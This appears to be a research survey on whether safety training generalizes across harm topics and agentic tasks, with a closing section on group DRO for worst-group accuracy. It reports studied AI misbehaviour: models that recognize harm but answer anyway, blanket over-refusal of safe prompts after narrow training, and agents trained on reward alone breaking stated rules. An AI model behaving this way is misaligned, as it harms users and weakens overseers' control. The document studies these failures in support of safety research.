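OLMo-3 can make moral judgments about a topic without refusing harmful requests on it. It might well judge it wrong to talk a pensioner into putting her savings in one stock, and still recommend the stock if nothing in the request activated the harm signal. Other models may work differently. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to depend on much broader moral content, though the full experiment was run only on OLMo-3.

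*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to the idea of a shared sense of harm. The researchers identified the parameters that contribute most to writing harmful responses, at most about one in 100,000, and set them to zero. When they zeroed parameters identified from one category, such as malware, the models also wrote far less hate speech and content about physical harm, even under jailbreaks. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

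The parameters that produce harmful text were much easier to separate from useful abilities in models with safety training than in models without it. In a series of OLMo-3 versions, the separation grew as safety training progressed. This suggests that safety training changes something that many topics share, although Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that extra training of any kind might have contributed. The evidence about refusal is also indirect, because these parameters are largely different from the ones behind refusal. A more direct test is to train refusal in one area, such as politics, and measure it in others.

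### Recognizing harm and answering anyway

A model can have a shared sense of harm across topics and still show mismatched generalization. Recognizing harm is itself an ability, so it can carry over to a new topic even when refusal doesn't.

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data. Even when the data is harmless, this can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals while leaving its ability to distinguish harmful requests intact. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 0.7% of these requests, and its weakened versions answered between 34% and 84%.

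For each original model, Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that turn activations into a harm score. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. This includes a version of Ministral-8B that answered 91.7% of harmful requests.

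The change appeared at the last token before the answer. With the original cutoff, the probe at that token missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened models, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. Versions that answered a larger number of harmful requests tended to have a smaller difference between the scores of harmful and harmless requests at that token (rank correlation −0.87). The requests that a model answered had also moved further toward the harmless side than those it still refused.

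These models still encoded that a request was harmful but had become less likely to refuse it. Cao and colleagues make no claim about cause, because a probe shows what the activations contain, not what the model uses. Their test was also fairly easy, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. On requests from other sources, the probes had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 even in the original models, and 0.67 to 0.93 when the harmless requests sounded harmful.

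Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They tested 15 models on harmful requests that sounded innocent and harmless requests that sounded alarming. Latent Guard, a published method that scores harm from the activations at the end of a request, had a median AUROC of 0.62, while a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the request reached 0.75. Better probes scored higher, but only matched other classifiers that used the text alone. At the same false-alarm rate as the models' own refusals, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests, while the refusals caught 32%.

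So a probe that finds harm in a model's activations may be finding little more than the wording of the request. For topic gaps, this means that a test of recognition needs harmful and harmless requests on the same subject in similar words, like the pairs that Park and colleagues wrote. If a tester has those, the two kinds of failure predict different results on a weak topic:

| Test on the weak topic | The model doesn't recognize the harm | The model recognizes the harm and answers anyway |
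|---|---|---|
| Harm scores for matched requests | Harmful and harmless requests score about the same | Harmful requests score higher |
| Asking the model whether a request could cause harm | It usually answers no | It usually answers yes |
| Adding general safety instructions | Little improvement, or many more refusals of harmless requests | Fewer violations, with few extra refusals |
| Most useful new training data | Pairs that teach the difference between harmful and harmless requests | Examples of the right response to harm the model already recognizes |

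Suppose harmless requests average 0 on M's harm score, harmful requests about weapons average 1, and M refuses anything above 0.6. If harmful medical requests average 0.5 and harmless ones 0.1, the score separates the two, but M will still answer most of the harmful ones. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 for medicine would fix most of the problem. If both kinds of medical request average 0.1, no cutoff will help, and M has to learn to tell them apart.

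Claude Fable 5.1 probably recognizes most harm and answers anyway, because it improved so much with a system prompt. Medical and financial advice could be different, because the harm in an answer often depends on facts about the user that the request leaves out.

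## Experiments that train on some topics or tasks and test on others

Measurements of a model's activations suggest that it represents harms on different topics in partly the same way, although Park and colleagues conclude that this shared part doesn't fully explain how safely a model behaves. Researchers can check whether refusal carries over to a new topic by leaving that topic out of safety training and then testing the model on it.

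### Leaving one topic out

The test needs three versions of the same model. One gets no safety training, one gets safety training on every topic, and one gets safety training on every topic except, say, medicine. The tester gives all three the same harmful medical requests and works out how much of the benefit of full training the third version got without seeing a single medical example:

transfer share = (violation rate with no safety training − rate with medicine left out) ÷ (violation rate with no safety training − rate with full training)

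Suppose the violation rate in medicine is 80% with no safety training, 35% with safety training that leaves out medicine, and 5% with full training. Training on other topics lowers the rate by 45 percentage points and full training lowers it by 75, so the transfer share is 45 ÷ 75, or 60%. A share of 100% would mean that the medical examples were unnecessary, and a share of zero would mean that training on other topics did not reduce violations in medicine.

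The tester should replace the missing medical examples with examples on other topics, so that all the safety-trained versions learn from the same amount of data. The tester should also remove requests that belong to two topics, such as one about forging a prescription. It is best to leave out each topic in turn, because refusal may carry over from crime to fraud but not from crime to medicine.

Most importantly, the tester must also ask harmless medical questions. If the version trained without medicine refuses 3% of them, it has probably learned something about harm that applies to medicine. If it refuses 60%, much of the fall in violations may come from blanket refusal, which means declining requests whether or not they are harmful.

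Comparing finished models can't replace this experiment. *aiXamine* (2026) evaluated finished models and found an average gap of 16.8 points between a model's best and worst categories in its safety alignment tests. Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of one test and below 70 in three others. *aiXamine* likens this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples but not the rule behind them. That may be right, but a low score could come either from a topic the company left out of training or from one it covered badly.

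### Training on harassment or crime alone

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues came close to the full design in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026). They started with a version of Mistral-7B that they had trained only to be helpful, which gave harmful responses to more than 90% of harmful test requests. They fine-tuned each copy of this model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many topics for the broad models, but only harassment or only illegal acts for the narrow models.

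The researchers then tested the harassment models on requests about chemical and biological harm, and the illegal-acts models on misinformation. To keep the test topics out of training, they had two judge models check 700 candidate training prompts for each pair of topics. The judges flagged two prompts in one set and none in the other.

Every narrow model was much safer than the helpful-only model, even on the topic left out of its training, but less safe than the matching broad model. The worst narrow model gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the helpful-only model, but it still gave them to roughly a third of requests or more, a rate too high for a product.

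The topics may be closer to each other than their names suggest. One test prompt in the chemical and biological category is about where to buy party drugs, which is closer to ordinary lawbreaking than to weapons. The safety benchmark, HarmBench, contains only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the narrow models became too cautious. The 500 helpful examples in each training set make blanket refusal less likely, but a fair test of overcaution would need harmless questions about chemistry and biology.

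Del Pinal and colleagues wrote their safety examples under four sets of principles: consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, and subordination to humans. The virtue ethics model was the safest overall among the broad models, but the consequentialist model was the safest among those trained only on harassment. The principles that work best on the training topics may therefore not be the ones that generalize best to other topics.

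The narrow models also learned the ethical principles behind their training responses. A model trained on consequentialist responses to harassment requests tended to agree with consequentialist statements unrelated to harassment. However, a model can endorse an ethical theory and still answer a dangerous question.

In the same experiment, the researchers dropped HarmBench's copyright requests because even their broad models did badly on them, as did larger models with full safety training. They suspect that their training prompts included little good material on copyright. If so, training on harassment, weapons, cybercrime and misinformation did not teach the models to refuse copyright requests. That isn't surprising, since a request to reproduce a song's lyrics has little in common with a request to write a threat.

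Two other experiments vary the mix of topics without holding one out completely. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), training on "local" harms alone cut one model's harmful responses by 71.1%, though such training usually helped most on local harms. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), Pham, Thalanki and colleagues added small sets of safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the result. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, the model scored 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones, and 1.32 with 150 spread evenly across harm categories.

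If refusal carried over perfectly between categories, spreading the examples across them would make no difference. It made a small difference at 150 examples and none at 500, where both methods scored 0.64. But a random sample of 500 probably covers most categories anyway, so this is only weak evidence of strong transfer. Pham and colleagues also found that larger safety sets made the model refuse more harmless prompts.

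### Training only on political persuasion

The most detailed evidence on blanket refusal comes from *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a model that would refuse to write propaganda or targeted political persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics, as a civics tutor might need to. Most chat models will write a persuasive political speech. The original Qwen3-8B refused only 9.47% of the harmful political prompts in their test.

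They generated about 40,000 harmful political prompts and had Qwen3-8B write refusals to them, then fine-tuned the model on those refusals. After four passes through the data, the results were:

- The refusal rate on harmful political prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%.
- The average rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak) fell from 26.26% to 0.14%.
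- The refusal rate on XSTest's 250 safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

After training on one topic, the model became almost perfectly safe on dozens of others, but it also went from refusing five of XSTest's safe prompts to refusing 185. The improvement may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to refuse, since a model that refused everything would also give no unsafe responses.

The reason is that every training example ended in a refusal, so the model could fit the data equally well by learning that political manipulation is harmful, that all politics is off limits, or that it should always refuse. The general benchmarks can't distinguish between these possibilities because refusing is a safe response to every request in them. XSTest can, and its results show a great deal of indiscriminate refusal. The model may still have learned something about harm, since XSTest's safe prompts are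 chosen to sound alarming and the model may have refused ordinary questions much less often.

A fairer estimate comes from models that also trained on harmless examples. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless prompts, with answers written by Qwen3-8B itself, to about 32,000 refusals. The table compares the results after 12 passes, averaged over two training runs:

| Training data | Harmful political prompts refused | Unsafe responses on general benchmarks | XSTest's safe prompts refused |
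|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Political refusals only | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Political refusals and harmless examples | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |

When the training data included harmless examples, the model still refused most requests for political manipulation but almost none of XSTest's safe prompts. Its unsafe rate on the general benchmarks was only about six points below the original model's, so most of the apparent transfer disappeared along with the blanket refusal.

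Roughly estimating the transfer share also requires results from a model trained on many topics. López-Ávila and colleagues cite results for ThinkSafe, a similar method applied to general harmful prompts. It averages 5.6% unsafe responses on the same three benchmarks, with 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. The transfer share is then (26.3 − 20.6) ÷ (26.3 − 5.6), or about 28%.

That figure could easily be wrong by a lot. The two projects used different numbers of passes and different filters, and may have used different subsets of the benchmarks. In the political runs with this kind of harmless data, the unsafe rate varied by about ten points during training, so stopping earlier would change the figure. For harmless prompts, the training also penalized the model for moving away from its original behavior, which may have undone some real transfer as well. The benchmarks partly overlap with the training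 topics, because HarmBench includes propaganda and false claims about elections. WildJailbreak includes disguised requests as well as plain ones, so the average covers both.

### What paired prompts add

López-Ávila and colleagues wrote 1,539 pairs of test prompts to check whether the model had learned the intended distinction within politics. Both prompts in a pair concern the same subject, but the model should refuse only one. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a 2020 refugee policy, and the other is a request to argue that the agency enforced the policy maliciously.

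A model trained on a simpler version of the data, without any harmless political prompts, refused 91.88% of the harmful prompts, which involved manipulation, and 32.94% of the harmless ones. Adding about 5,000 harmless political prompts to its training, each written as the counterpart of a harmful one, lowered these rates to 87.72% and 4.16%. Youden's J, the difference between the two rates, rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

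A model can't do well on such pairs by avoiding politics or by refusing everything. But both sides of each pair are about politics, so the pairs measure how well the model learned the topic it was trained on. To test whether training generalizes to other topics, a tester would need pairs on a topic that training left out.

There is some evidence that the improvement was mostly limited to the topic used in training. In another comparison, training on harmless political prompts with verified answers cut over-refusal on the harmless side of the political pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%. These pairs test whether a model can tell a question about politics from a request for propaganda. Over-refusal stayed at 13.2% on XSTest, which tests similar distinctions on other topics, such as between a question about killing a computer process and a request for violence. The unsafe rate on the general benchmarks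 barely changed. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, also improved greatly on the political pairs and hardly at all elsewhere.

### The prompts that disappeared from the training data

López-Ávila and colleagues also found a problem that can arise before training starts. To produce each refusal, they gave Qwen3-8B a harmful prompt with an added instruction to refuse, then had a judge model, WildGuard, check whether the response was a refusal. In one version of the data, a single attempt failed on 8,009 prompts (19.88%). A standard pipeline drops such prompts from the training data.

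The prompts that a model answers even when told to refuse may be the hardest examples in the set. The model probably doesn't recognize them as harmful, or has a strong habit of answering requests like them. Dropping them leaves training data made up of cases the model already finds fairly easy.

Filtering out the responses where the model failed to refuse could widen a topic gap without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts about weapons and 1,000 about financial advice, and the model fails to refuse 2% of the first set and 40% of the second. After filtering, 980 weapons examples remain but only 600 financial ones, and the 400 missing financial examples are the ones where the model most needed training. Giving more weight to the remaining 600 wouldn't restore the missing kinds of request. The strict filter used to build the STAR-1 training set, which kept fewer than 6%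 of candidate responses, could have had a similar effect.

Retrying the failed prompts with stronger instructions cut the number of dropped prompts to 79, or 0.20%. The researchers don't claim that this produced a better final model, and they didn't test how a model trained on the easier prompts handles the dropped ones. That test would be simple and useful. For now, a developer can at least count the dropped prompts by topic.

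### From moral judgments to harmful requests

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tested a larger jump between training and test tasks. They used two methods to train on 251,334 moral judgments about everyday behavior, with no harmful requests, and checked whether the model then refused more harmful requests.

Direct preference optimization, a standard method, trains a model to favor one response over another, in this case the correct moral verdict over a wrong one. The other method, which Li and colleagues developed, adjusts the model's activations, without using its responses, so that actions people judge similarly produce similar activations.

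Preference training taught the models to give the right verdict about 69% to 78% of the time, but made them less safe. Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench rose from 26.2% to 37.6%. Adjusting the activations improved the verdicts only slightly but cut the HarmBench rate to 14.7%. The results changed in the same directions for three other models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

Learning to call an action wrong therefore doesn't ensure that a model will refuse to help with it. The rise after preference training may be partly a side effect of fine-tuning, since training on harmless data can also weaken refusal. The second method changed something that both tasks depend on, though part of its benefit seems to have come from extra caution. All three Qwen3 models refused more of XSTest's safe prompts afterwards, and Qwen3-8B's combined score for refusing unsafe prompts and answering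 safe ones fell by 4.6 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b improved on both kinds of prompt, but it initially refused so many safe prompts that it had a lot of room to improve.

Li and colleagues also trained models on shuffled judgments, in which the verdicts no longer matched the actions. For Qwen3-8B, this produced about a fifth of the HarmBench improvement that unshuffled judgments did, so most of the benefit depended on the verdicts matching the actions.

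### Why safe behavior may be harder to carry over between tasks

Models increasingly act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks such as updating customer records. Here safety depends on how the agent does the work as well as on whether it agrees to do it. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behavior is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks than behavior that ignores safety. Their argument runs as follows:

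1. For each task there is a best way to act, so an agent has to learn a rule that turns a task description into behavior.
2. Such a rule is harder to learn from examples if a small change in the task can require a large change in behavior.
3. Safety requirements often make the right behavior more sensitive to the task.
4. An agent can therefore be equally good at safe and unsafe behavior on the tasks in its training, and still do worse at safe behavior on new ones.

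The standard measure of the sensitivity in the second step is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. Suppose an agent knows the right behavior at task settings spaced 0.1 apart, so a new task between them is at most 0.05 from a familiar one. The right behavior for the new task can then differ from that for the familiar task by at most 0.1 if the Lipschitz constant is 2, and by as much as 1 if it is 20.

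Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of the third step for a simple mathematical system:

next state = A × current state + B × action + D × disturbance

The agent earns more reward for keeping the state near a target with little effort. The task determines which parts of the state matter most. Without safety, the agent plans for the average outcome, and with safety, it plans for the worst disturbance within a limit. Under certain conditions on the system, they show that:

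Lipschitz constant with safety ≥ c × Lipschitz constant without safety

c = α³ ÷ (a × (2 + 4b²r))

The size of A is a, the size of B is b, and r is larger when actions are penalized less. α, which is between 0 and 1, describes how closely certain features of the system line up. If α, b and r are all 1, then c = 1/(6a). For a = 0.02, c is about 8, so the safe rule is at least eight times as sensitive. For a = 0.2, c is about 0.8, and the theorem no longer shows that the safe rule is more sensitive. In simulations, the safe rule was consistently more sensitive, even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

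The researchers then trained agents to imitate two kinds of teacher, one that acts safely and one that ignores safety. In one experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to different destinations. In another, Llama-3.2-1B learned to handle customer records from GPT-5.2, which either had safety rules in its instructions or didn't. The rules covered matters such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. The table shows how far each agent's behavior was from its teacher's:

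| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids danger zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The two experiments use different units. On customer records, error on new tasks rose by about 7% when the teacher ignored safety and by about 57% when it followed the rules. The quadcopter agents did badly on new destinations with any teacher, but six to eight times worse with a safe one.

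These errors measure how closely an agent imitates its teacher, so an agent that warned the user in different words could have a high error and still be safe. The customer-records agent is also tiny by current standards, and a stronger model might learn the purpose of the rules instead of copying the teacher's steps. Slutzky and colleagues tested only imitation learning, so their experiments don't cover agents that learn from the results of their own actions.

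The theory fits the political experiment quite well. A model that refuses every request has a Lipschitz constant of zero because its behavior never changes, so blanket refusal carries over perfectly to new topics. Answering one political question while refusing another in nearly the same words requires a sharp change in behavior, and this selective refusal didn't carry over.

### Safety training that reached new rules

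Results from reinforcement learning are more encouraging. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built simulated work tasks in which an agent can earn more reward by breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on requests to an outside service. He trained one version of Qwen3.5-4B on reward alone and another with a penalty for any violation. Both versions trained on two kinds of task about limited resources, and the instructions always stated the rules.

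On 24 new tasks, Shen varied the size of the allowance and the wording of the rule. He counted violations that earned more reward than any strategy within the rules could. In 288 attempts, the original model committed 10 such violations, the reward-only model 135, and the penalty-trained model 1.

Shen then replaced the overall limit with separate limits for each account, a kind of rule that had not appeared in training. The penalty-trained model broke a rule in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the original model and 78 for the reward-only one. When Shen raised the limits, the penalty-trained model used the extra allowance in 94 of 96 attempts, compared with 60 for the original model. For an agent, using a permitted allowance is equivalent to answering a harmless question, so this result rules out the explanation that the model broke fewer rules simply because it had become overcautious.

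Other tests differed more from the training tasks. In some, the agent had to release a finished product with an up-to-date test report and approval, and the owner changed the requirements partway through. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent broke no rule. For the three release tasks, an attempt counted only if the agent also finished the work.

| Test | Original model | Trained on reward alone | Trained with penalty |
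|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits for each account | 66% | 19% | 84% |
| Release with changing requirements | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| The same kind of release, set in public services | 27% | 33% | 46% |
| Release with changing requirements and permissions | 42% | 45% | 56% |
| Spending limits, after training only on repair and certification | 40% | 25% | 44% |

Shen mostly compares the penalty-trained model with the reward-only one. This overstates the transfer, because training on reward alone often made the model worse than the original. On the release task with changing requirements, the penalty-trained model was 36 points safer than the reward-only model but 22 points safer than the original. The 22-point improvement is still large, and it was on a kind of rule the model had never trained on.

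Transfer weakened when the agent had to combine rules. The penalty-trained model had trained on permissions and done well on changing requirements alone, but when requirements and permissions both changed, it broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts.

Penalty training hardly made the model safer than the original in the last row, where the agents trained only on repairing and certifying work and then had to keep to a spending limit. The penalty-trained model broke the limit in 27 of 48 attempts, against 29 for the original. On a fresh set of spending tasks, both models broke it in 39 of 62 attempts. Penalty training still did better than reward-only training, which led to 46 violations on the fresh set.

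The penalty-trained model scored low in public services for a different reason, which is that the setting was harder to begin with. It succeeded in 22 of 48 attempts there, compared with 42 of 48 on tasks with the same underlying structure that Shen set in a warehouse. But the original model also did far worse in public services, with 13 successes compared with 37 in the warehouse, so training helped more in public services.

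Shen's results don't contradict those of Slutzky and colleagues. On both of the larger sets of release tasks, all three versions of the model completed all the work, but even the safest broke rules in 11% to 44% of attempts. Still, safe behavior can clearly extend to some new tasks, at least when the instructions state the rules and the agent practices following them. The main experiments used one small model, so it is hard to say how much better a frontier model would do.

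### How far transfer has reached

The evidence for transfer is strongest when the test is similar to the training. Shen's agent followed its rules when they were reworded, when they set new limits and when the limits were divided up differently, while still using whatever permission it had. It also improved when requirements changed, which was a bigger departure from its training, but it was still far from reliable when rules were combined.

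Refusal probably carries over between familiar kinds of harm, such as from harassment to dangerous chemicals. A shared mechanism would make this more likely, and Orgad and colleagues found signs of one even when they excluded the tested category from the data they used to find it. But nobody has shown how much of this transfer would remain after a check with matched harmless questions. In the political experiment, adding harmless training examples removed most of the transfer.

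There is little good evidence on whether refusal carries over to harms that look unlike the training examples. The copyright results suggest that it may not carry over at all, and none of these experiments left medical, legal or financial advice out of the safety training. An experiment that did would be the most important one for the invented model M, whose safety training works on weapons but not on medicine or money. It would need three versions of one model and a few hundred matched pairs of medical questions, which a university lab could easily manage.

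## Training for the worst group

A developer who finds a weak topic can add examples of it to the training data. But ordinary training minimizes the mean loss over all examples, which can be low even when the loss on one group is high. Researchers in image and text classification have studied this problem for years. Their best-known method is group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the group where it is highest.

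### A shortcut that works for 95% of the birds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The model had to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. About 240 of the 4,795 images are exceptions, including only 56 waterbirds on land.

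A model can approach this task by learning what the birds look like or by using a much simpler rule based only on the background. The background rule gets 95% of the training images right and the other 5% wrong. Learning a rule that works on most of the data for the wrong reason is called shortcut learning. Training on average loss encourages it because, once the model uses the background, only 5% of the images still have a high loss, and a large network can memorize those individually. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network this way, and it classified 97.3% of test images correctly when the groups were weighted to match the training mix, but only 60.0% of the images in its worst group.

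Models also learn shortcuts from real datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a model that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another that diagnosed pneumonia from hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays. Test images from the same hospitals would have the same markers, so the pneumonia model would still score well on them.

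Sagawa and colleagues used two other datasets. In CelebA, the model has to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men. In MultiNLI, it reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in this dataset often contain words like "never", so a model can guess "contradiction" when it sees such a word, without comparing the sentences.

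### The two objectives

Group DRO needs a list of groups. Sagawa and colleagues made one group for each combination of the correct label and the shortcut feature, which gives four groups for Waterbirds and six for MultiNLI. The two kinds of training then choose the model as follows:

average-loss training: choose θ to minimize (1 ÷ n) × sum over all examples i of ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

group DRO: choose θ to minimize the maximum over groups g of (1 ÷ n_g) × sum over examples i in group g of ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

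Here θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ is an input such as a photograph, and yᵢ is its correct label. The loss ℓ is higher when the model gives the correct label a lower probability. There are n examples, n_g of them in group g. Only training requires group labels, so the trained model can classify a new photograph without one.

Suppose 95% of the examples belong to one group and 5% to another. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the large group and 2.0 on the small one, and model B has losses of 0.3 and 0.4. The average loss is 0.195 for A and 0.305 for B, so training on average loss selects A. Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss, which is 2.0 for A and 0.4 for B, so it selects B.

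The group DRO objective can also be written with weights. If L_g is the average loss on group g, then:

worst-group loss = maximum over weights q of the sum over groups of q_g × L_g

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. Average-loss training instead fixes each group's weight at its share of the data, which is about 1.2% for waterbirds on land. A model with a low worst-group loss will have a low loss on any mix of the same groups, but group DRO gives no guarantee about any other group.

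### One step of the algorithm

Jumping straight to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, because a different group may be worst a moment later. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced moves the weights gradually:

1. Measure the current loss on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(step size × loss), then divide all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1 again.
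3. Update the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss, so that groups with larger weights have more influence.

Take three groups with equal weights, losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and a step size of 1:

| Group | Old weight | Loss | exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.50 |

The third group now has half the influence on the next update. If the losses stayed the same for another step, its weight would rise to about 0.67. Normally, though, its loss would start to fall, and another group's weight would catch up. With a step size of 0.1, the third group's weight after the first step would be only 0.35.

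In practice, the algorithm estimates the losses from small batches of examples and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. The proof requires a convex loss (roughly, one with a single valley), which neural networks don't have.

### Why group DRO failed on large networks

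With standard settings, group DRO did little for the worst group on two of the three datasets. The table shows worst-group test accuracy:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
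| Average loss, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so the average loss and the worst-group loss were both close to zero, and minimizing one nearly minimized the other. The group weights also stop changing at that point, because the algorithm multiplies each weight by an exponential of its group's loss, and exp(0) is 1. The worst group did badly only on new images. On CelebA, the group DRO model got 100% of the worst group right in training and 41.1% in testing, presumably because it had memorized much of that group.

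Sagawa and colleagues fixed this by stopping the networks from fitting every training example. One method was a stronger ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss and so discourages the large parameters that memorizing tends to need. They raised the multiple from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other method was early stopping, which meant training the image models for one pass through the data instead of 50 or 300, and the text model for three instead of 20. Stronger penalties didn't help on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

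A network that can't fit every example must get some wrong, and the training objective determines which. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network trained on average loss correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples, compared with 97.5% for the one trained with group DRO. This is why stronger regularization (limiting how closely a network can fit its training data) made average-loss training worse and group DRO much better.

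Small groups still had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points lower than training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C ÷ √n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that they tuned. With C = 2, this adds about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

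They chose settings such as C using a Waterbirds validation set in which half of each type of bird appeared on water and half on land. Most developers wouldn't have this advantage. Delzer and Bender kept the shortcut in their validation data and found that choosing settings became unreliable because so few examples came from the small groups.

### Balanced sampling

The simplest alternative is to show the model equal numbers of examples from every group. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues did this in two ways in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the size of the smallest, and reweighting keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often.

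Subsampling leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, but it still reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO, a difference within the margin of error. Across four datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% for subsampling, 78.4% for reweighting and 80.5% for group DRO. Training was about seven times as fast with subsampling as with group DRO.

Throwing data away can work better than reweighting it for the same reason that group DRO failed at first. If a network fits every example, reweighting them has little effect, but removing most of the majority examples makes the background useless as a predictor. When Idrissi and colleagues limited their comparison to weakly regularized models, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, compared with 12 for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that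 discarding data can help the worst group for one kind of linear classifier when extreme examples are fairly common.

Equal numbers aren't always best, though. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a separate weight for each example, and its best models used weights that left the groups unequal.

### Methods that need fewer group labels

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, so several methods try to manage with labels for a small validation set.

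Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly and collects the examples it gets wrong. If that model has learned the shortcut, most of its mistakes should be examples where the shortcut fails. The method then trains a second model on data that repeats those examples several times. The mistakes also include mislabelled examples, so the second model may train repeatedly on wrong labels.

Another approach retrains only the last layer, which turns a network's internal features into a decision. It assumes that the network has already learned features for both birds and backgrounds in ordinary training, but that the last layer relies too much on the backgrounds. Deep feature reweighting, the original version, freezes the rest of the network and fits a new last layer to a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group.

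Some researchers reported that retraining the last layer helped even without balanced data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this by separately varying the balance of the original training data and the held-out data. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when the held-out data was better balanced. Automatic feature reweighting uses no group labels in training and gives extra weight to held-out examples that the first model got wrong. Hill and colleagues conclude that this method works mainly because it balances the groups indirectly.

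Other methods infer the groups first and then apply group DRO or balancing. Some learn to predict groups from a small labelled set, and others cluster the network's features. Because clusters have numbers rather than descriptive names, *UNMASK* (2026) produces readable rules instead. The inferred groups needn't be exact. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged about twice as many exceptions as Waterbirds contains, but balancing with them still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single training run.

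### How the methods compare now

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the most recent comparisons of worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method, POTER, gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small reference set drawn mostly from the rare groups.

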